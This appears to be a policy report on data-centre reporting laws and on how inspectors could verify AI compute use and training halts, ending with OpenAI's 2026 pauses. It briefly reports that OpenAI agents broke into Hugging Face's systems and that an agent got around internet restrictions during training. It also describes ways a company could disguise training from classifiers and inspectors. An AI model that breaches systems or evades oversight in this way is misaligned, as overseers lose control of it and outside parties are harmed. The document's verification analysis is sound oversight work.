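In September 2026 the Commission announced a public efficiency label for each site, starting in August 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Parliament and the member states had two months to object. The label would show the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, but not its total electricity use, according to the Greek technology news site InfoCom. InfoCom also reports that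 sites serving only national defence and civil protection are exempt from reporting. An AI training cluster used only by the military would therefore be missing even if every company complied.

The same amendments would end the reporting of data traffic into and out of each site. Traffic is one of the few fields that might help to tell training from serving users, since users exchange data with a site all day and a training run needs little outside traffic.

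Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data-centre operators notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, give it information, and report serious incidents, according to the UK government. The bill was at report stage in the House of Lords when Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* described it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

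The bill would cover data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the second threshold is higher because a failure at such a site would affect the public less. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI training, but the threshold is still low enough to be useful, because 10 megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, fewer than the 10,000 at which a cluster register might start.

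Regulators may miss the training that cloud companies do for themselves. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centres that serve as infrastructure for another regulated service, such as a cloud, because the same operation would otherwise face two sets of duties. Ofcom might then have information about the cloud service but not about the data centre where the company also trains its own models.

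The bill isn't meant to stop AI, and ministers have resisted using it that way. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon, the government answered that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The government has also committed to sharing information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so China could not get a site's details this way.

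Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, The Jakarta Post reports. The European rule does not require the number of chips. The Malaysian government expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The duty to declare chips will cover only those under US export controls, so a cluster of other chips could stay undeclared.

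If Malaysia and the United States exchanged their data, they could compare Malaysia's figures for American chips with the monthly reports that suppliers now send to BIS about American companies. If a supplier reported 160,000 H100s for a site and its operator declared 120,000, someone would have to account for the other 40,000. Malaysia would still know little about who uses the chips. Johari's ministry has no details yet of operators' Chinese customers, and an analyst at MBSB Research points out that landlords who rent out space may not know who the users are.

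The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would cover AI sites above 50 megawatts, including groups of connected facilities. Operators would report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish everything except confidential commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the agency could impose a penalty only once a report was six months late, and that the bill doesn't set an amount. The bill went to two House committees in June 2026 and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

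The bill's sponsors chose 50 megawatts for environmental reasons, but a site of that size, with about 33,000 H100s, could only just reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in ninety days.

| Record | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | Chip count | Who sees a single site's data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports | 500 kW of computing equipment | 400 | No | Commission and host country | In force |
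| UK bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW for a company's own site | 800, or 8,000 | Not among the duties described | Ofcom, and possibly some allies | Before Parliament in October 2026 |
| Malaysian disclosure | Not announced | Unknown | Yes, for chips under US controls | Malaysian government | Bill expected in 2027 |
| H.R. 9183 | Above 50 MW for the site | 33,000 | Not among the duties described | Public, except commercial secrets | In committee |

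Singapore has gone further than any of these and now licenses large data centres. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* lists the thresholds as 10 megawatts of electrical capacity or a set revenue from local users. An operator with no customers would seem to need a licence based on its electrical capacity alone. The licence conditions cover security, resilience and energy efficiency, so the regulator would know about the site but not necessarily what ran there.

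### What outsiders can see

An analyst can estimate a site's power from permits, electricity contracts and satellite images. The images help because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. A site with 100 cooling units that each remove 3 megawatts can't use much more than 300 megawatts for long. It may use much less, because operators install spares. European operators have to report their spare cooling as, for example, N+1 (one unit more than needed) or 2N (twice as many as needed). At a 2N site, counting every unit would give twice the true power.

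Converting power to chips adds more uncertainty. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. With 20 per cent added for cooling, networking and storage, an H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip about 2.1, so

946,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 630,000 H100s

946,000 kW ÷ 2.1 kW ≈ 450,000 Blackwell chips ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

If the addition is between 10 and 40 per cent, the range widens to between 540,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A 10 per cent error in the power figure would widen it further, to between 490,000 and 1.4 million. Epoch AI's own more recent count for the site is 1.48 million, which is above even that range. Either SpaceX has added chips since September or its chips do more work per watt than Blackwell, and we can't tell which from the power figure alone.

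An estimate this rough is enough to show that a site must register, since even the lowest number is nearly fifty times a threshold of 10,000. It wouldn't expose a moderate lie. If SpaceX declared 900,000 H100-equivalents and left out another 160,000, both the declared and the true total would fall inside the range. For a European site, the planned label would at least replace the guess about cooling with the site's PUE.

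Chip sales records narrow the range far more, because suppliers know exactly how many chips of each type they delivered. But these records don't show where the chips are now, so officials need both kinds of evidence. If a company has bought 1.1 million H100-equivalents and its declared sites have power for at most 700,000, the rest may be in boxes awaiting installation or at an undeclared site.

How easily a company can hide a site depends on the site's size and surroundings. Clark (2026), in *Data centres*, puts the total capacity of British data centres at about 2 gigawatts. A new 300-megawatt site would equal 15 per cent of that, and the grid operator would almost certainly notice it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only about 15 megawatts and looks from above like any other data centre of that size. Satellites are therefore most useful for finding large sites, which are already the hardest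 to hide.

Outside observers can also tell whether a site is working, for instance from its electricity supply or the heat it gives off. Chips draw far more power when running a job than when idle. But Heim and colleagues point out that power doesn't rise in proportion to computing performance, so a meter reading can't simply be converted into a number of operations. In the Texas case, a drop from 300 megawatts to about 60 would fit the company's claim that only the 40,000 chips for users were still working. If the power stayed at 300, the company might be defying the order, or it might have given the idle chips to users, which the order allows.

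### Counting the chips

Inspectors can check the declared number without opening every rack. The 200,000 H100s sit in 25,000 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors choose servers at random, read the serial numbers electronically, and compare them with the declaration and the chipmaker's records. If a fraction f of the declared servers is missing, the chance that a sample of n servers includes at least one missing server is roughly

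1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the company has moved 250 servers (2,000 chips), or 1 per cent of its total, to a secret site and still declares them in Texas. Inspecting a sample of 300 servers would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fraud. This would take perhaps a day or two, and would work only if the company didn't know in advance which racks the inspectors would choose. To detect 25 missing servers with the same confidence, they would have to sample nearly 3,000.

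Sampling tests only whether the declared chips are present. It can't find a server that the company never listed, unless it is in the same building and an inspector sees it. To find undeclared sites, officials depend on sales records, power companies and informants.

### Accounting for the compute

Inspectors also need to know how much work the chips did. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe a theoretical and an empirical way to do it. The theoretical estimate comes from applying the training formula to all the chips that were available, with an assumed utilisation.

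For the empirical estimate, the operator reads counters on the chips that record how many instructions they have executed, the data moving to and from their memory, and the traffic between servers. This can be much more precise, although some of the operations counted will be unrelated to the run. Heim and colleagues also recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because a developer that moves a run between providers may keep the total low at each one but can't hide the rate.

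A company that owns its cluster also controls the software that reads the counters. Inspectors would need their own instruments, or at least a way to check the readings against something the company doesn't control, such as the electric utility's meter.

The accuracy inspectors need depends on the limit set for training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, the Texas site's 200,000 chips could perform about 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in ninety days. A forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> would take 1.6 per cent of that, so an inspector who could account for 95 per cent of the work could still miss three such runs in the other 5 per cent. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, a forbidden run would take 16 per cent, so the same inspector could rule it out.

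This is a serious difficulty for treaties with low limits. Utilisation alone varies between 30 and 50 per cent in large training runs, so an estimate based on an assumed utilisation can't be accurate to anywhere near 1.6 per cent. The difficulty is also a reason to switch most of the chips off during a halt. If only the 40,000 chips that serve users were running, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 8 per cent of the site's remaining compute, and inspectors would have a fifth as many chips to watch.

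The company would account for those 40,000 chips with logs of users' requests. Inspectors could test the logs by having the same model reproduce a random sample of the answers. A company could cheat by adding its own requests to the logs, but it would have to use compute to answer each false request that it wanted to pass the test.

### Telling training from other work

When a company's declarations don't account for all its chips, someone has to find out what the rest were used for. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification, and they think it is likely feasible for large-scale pre-training (the main stage of training) and large-scale inference.

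In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little outside the building. Chips that answer users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. Inspectors wouldn't need to see code or training data to tell the two apart. Most providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 already collected this kind of data on chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

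Supporters of the method can point to a classifier that, in 2022, identified workloads from ten types of neural network with 95 per cent accuracy. It was trained on technical records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, published by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other studies reached similar results for scientific computing, some using only power draw.

Classification would probably be less accurate at the Texas site. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than a company would use, and nobody tried to deceive the classifier. They also tested whether it could recognise the type of network, which is a different task from deciding whether a site is training models or serving users.

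Even with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, the classifier would flag mostly innocent jobs when forbidden training runs are rare. Suppose inspectors classify 1,000 large jobs in a quarter, ten of them forbidden runs, and the classifier is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so only about one flagged job in six would be a forbidden run. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator. Inspectors could use the classifier to decide where to look, but a government would need better evidence before it accused a company or another state.

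Checking the same job every day for ninety days would average out random errors, but a training job disguised as inference on Monday will still look like inference on Tuesday. The company could disguise it by varying the load or sending meaningless traffic out of the building. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to reduce performance somewhat. If a disguise cut training speed by 30 per cent, a ninety-day run would take about 129 days, and a company that had defied a halt order might accept that delay.

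Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect a declaration for each large job, train a classifier on known jobs for each type of hardware, and follow up when the classifier is unsure or disagrees with the declaration. On a company-owned cluster, inspectors could ask the engineers to run an ordinary training job for an hour and then an ordinary inference job, and use recordings of both for comparison. The inspectors would need to choose the jobs themselves, because the company could otherwise supply a misleading example.

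Physical limits are easier to check than software. Heim and colleagues note that knowing which servers can communicate shows which could have worked on the same job. If the cables between racks are disconnected, each rack can still answer users if the model fits in it, but the racks can't easily train a large model together. An inspector can seal a cable tray and check the seal a month later. However, newer training methods that need little traffic between groups of chips might work over the connection left for users.

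In the longer term, developers may be able to use the chips themselves to prove facts about a job to an inspector, such as how much compute it used. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can confirm what software ran without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in ordinary operation, and that research on proving facts about training was less advanced than research on testing finished models. Company-owned clusters are hard to check this way too, because the company being checked physically holds the chips and has plenty of time to look for a way to tamper with them.

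### OpenAI's pauses

These checks can be tried on a real case, because OpenAI twice announced in 2026 that it had paused some of its training. In July, during a security test, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

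The pause in September was wider. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Outsiders depended on OpenAI's account even to learn why it had paused.

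They could confirm very little about the pauses themselves. Users could see which released models still worked, but not whether OpenAI was training an unreleased one. Oracle, which runs the site in Abilene, Texas, could have checked OpenAI's chip-hours and perhaps the traffic between servers, but no American law required it to report either.

Power use also couldn't have shown whether the pause was real. OpenAI could have used the freed chips to serve users or run other research, so Abilene might have drawn full power throughout a real pause. A fall in power use wouldn't have proved much either, because OpenAI rents from several providers and could have moved the work to another one.

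Even an inspector with a good classifier would have struggled to verify the August pause. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for one group of models, so other training was still allowed on the same chips. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pre-training, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts for the company to score, which uses chips in much the same way as answering users. To tell whether a paused model or a permitted one was being trained, the inspector would have needed access to the code or the company's training records.

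In two weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, Abilene's 1.02 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as much as the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke its word, and a company that wanted to hide training would be unlikely to announce a pause nobody had demanded. With the kind of training records that OpenAI promised METR in November, METR could have checked in August that the largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until the 28th. But to establish that no other run had taken its place, METR would have needed the logs of every cluster OpenAI used.
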